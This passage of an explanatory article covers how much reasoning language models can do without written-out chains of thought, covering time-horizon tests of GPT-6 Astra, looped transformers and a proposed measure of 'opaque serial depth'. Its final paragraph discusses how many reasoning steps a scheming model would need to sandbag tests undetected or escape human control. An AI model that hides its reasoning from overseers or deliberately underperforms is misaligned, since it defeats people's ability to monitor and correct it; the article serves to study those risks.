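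Trained networks are not minimal circuits, so these experiments are only limited evidence on Christiano's question. Gradient descent improves a network's score without changing its size, so a trained network may have many more gates than it needs. Even if Leela's network looks ahead, the smallest circuit that plays equally well might not. The reverse is just as possible, because a large network has room for thousands of rules of thumb that a smaller circuit might have to replace with a search.

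### Answers without written reasoning

Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning first. To test them without it, researchers tell a model to answer immediately and compare its success with how long the same problems take people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the maths problems that take a person 3.5 minutes without written reasoning. Redwood found that this time had been doubling every nine months, although a model had estimated the human times.

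GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to do far better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a broader mix of tasks. The estimate is rough because Astra got at least 98% right on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. For the tasks with short answers, the first calculation gave 2.5 hours. The testers then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes.

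The results for individual tasks are more informative about search. Astra was always right when it had to follow a chain of up to ten lookups. Following such a chain takes many steps, but it isn't search because there are no options to choose between. Astra also solved 78% of the chess puzzles, but only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKens, which are similar number puzzles. Sudokus and KenKens often require trying possibilities and ruling them out.

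Depth is not the only limit on these answers. When the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler, Astra's accuracy on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points. The model processes the extra tokens in parallel, so they add a lot of width but almost no depth. But ten filler numbers lowered Astra's accuracy on one test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.

Astra might have seen some of the test questions in training, so Rohan Subramani made up new ones. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra always got this right, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the last national capital down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube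 only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

OpenAI's interface showed no hidden reasoning tokens in any of these tests. Subramani thinks Astra probably didn't find shortcuts for most of the questions, though he doesn't rule it out. His 24 prompts were not a systematic sample. On one of them, which involved decoding a message, both models failed every time.

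It is unclear how Astra does this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. Press reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once. Subramani suspects that looping is especially useful for chains of facts. Suppose a network identifies the right city in layer 40, but layer 10 stores the name of the city's airport. An ordinary network has already passed layer 10, but a looped network can look up the name on its next pass.

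Raschka, who writes about machine learning, doesn't think looping is special in this respect, because ordinary layers also add hidden computation and a larger model would have the same advantage. Some evidence suggests that repeating layers helps even when a network wasn't trained to repeat them. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that repeating a middle block of layers in models that had gained layers during training improved performance on some basic reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two.

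Looping through 60 layers twice takes as many gates as running 120 layers once, but needs only half as many parameters. A limit on circuit size, measured in gates, would therefore favour neither design, while a limit on parameters would favour looping.

### When the model writes its reasoning down

A model that writes out its reasoning reads each new token back in, so every pass can build on the ones before it. A single circuit for the whole computation would need one copy of the network per token. If one pass has a depth of 10,000, 5,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 50 million steps in a row. The model can try an option, write down why it fails and try another. A single pass can't carry this kind of search very far. Limiting each pass therefore limits the whole computation only if developers also limit the number of passes.

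These extra steps have to pass through text that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through anything readable. In the example, it stays at 10,000 however much the model writes. But if the model fed its activations back in without turning them into words, all 50 million steps would be opaque. If a memory kept activations from one query to the next, the number of layers and tokens would no longer limit this depth.

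Estimates of a model's opaque depth depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, passing draft words and numerical information from one revision to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque depth is at most 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can interpret everything it passes on, and at most 28.6 times if they can't.

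Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding. Roughly, a model's output counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating human writing or other media that people understand, and if later changes neither added new kinds of output nor turned the words into a code for something else. For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d numbers per token and an input of S tokens, the opaque depth is then about

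L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and about a million tokens, this comes to 9,300. Doubling the width adds only 400, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text and has an opaque depth above 17,000, and this maximum has grown slowly in recent years. They think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still fit Pachocki's statement.

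The measure has known flaws. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of operations that take many steps but very little computation. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a fault in their definition. The measure also counts reasoning as readable even if training has made it garbled. They accepted this because they wanted a figure that developers can calculate before training a model.

A low opaque depth still leaves room for simple deception. Carlsmith assumed that a schemer needs at least ten steps to decide to behave well, and a single pass has thousands, although his steps are presumably much larger than single additions. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, takes zero to three links in a chain of reasoning. He thinks that it takes more links to sandbag undetected when people are trying hard to catch it, and many more to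 escape human control. Astra can already manage four or five links on questions about fairly obscure facts, but his tests measured only whether it could reach the right answer, not whether it had a goal to hide.
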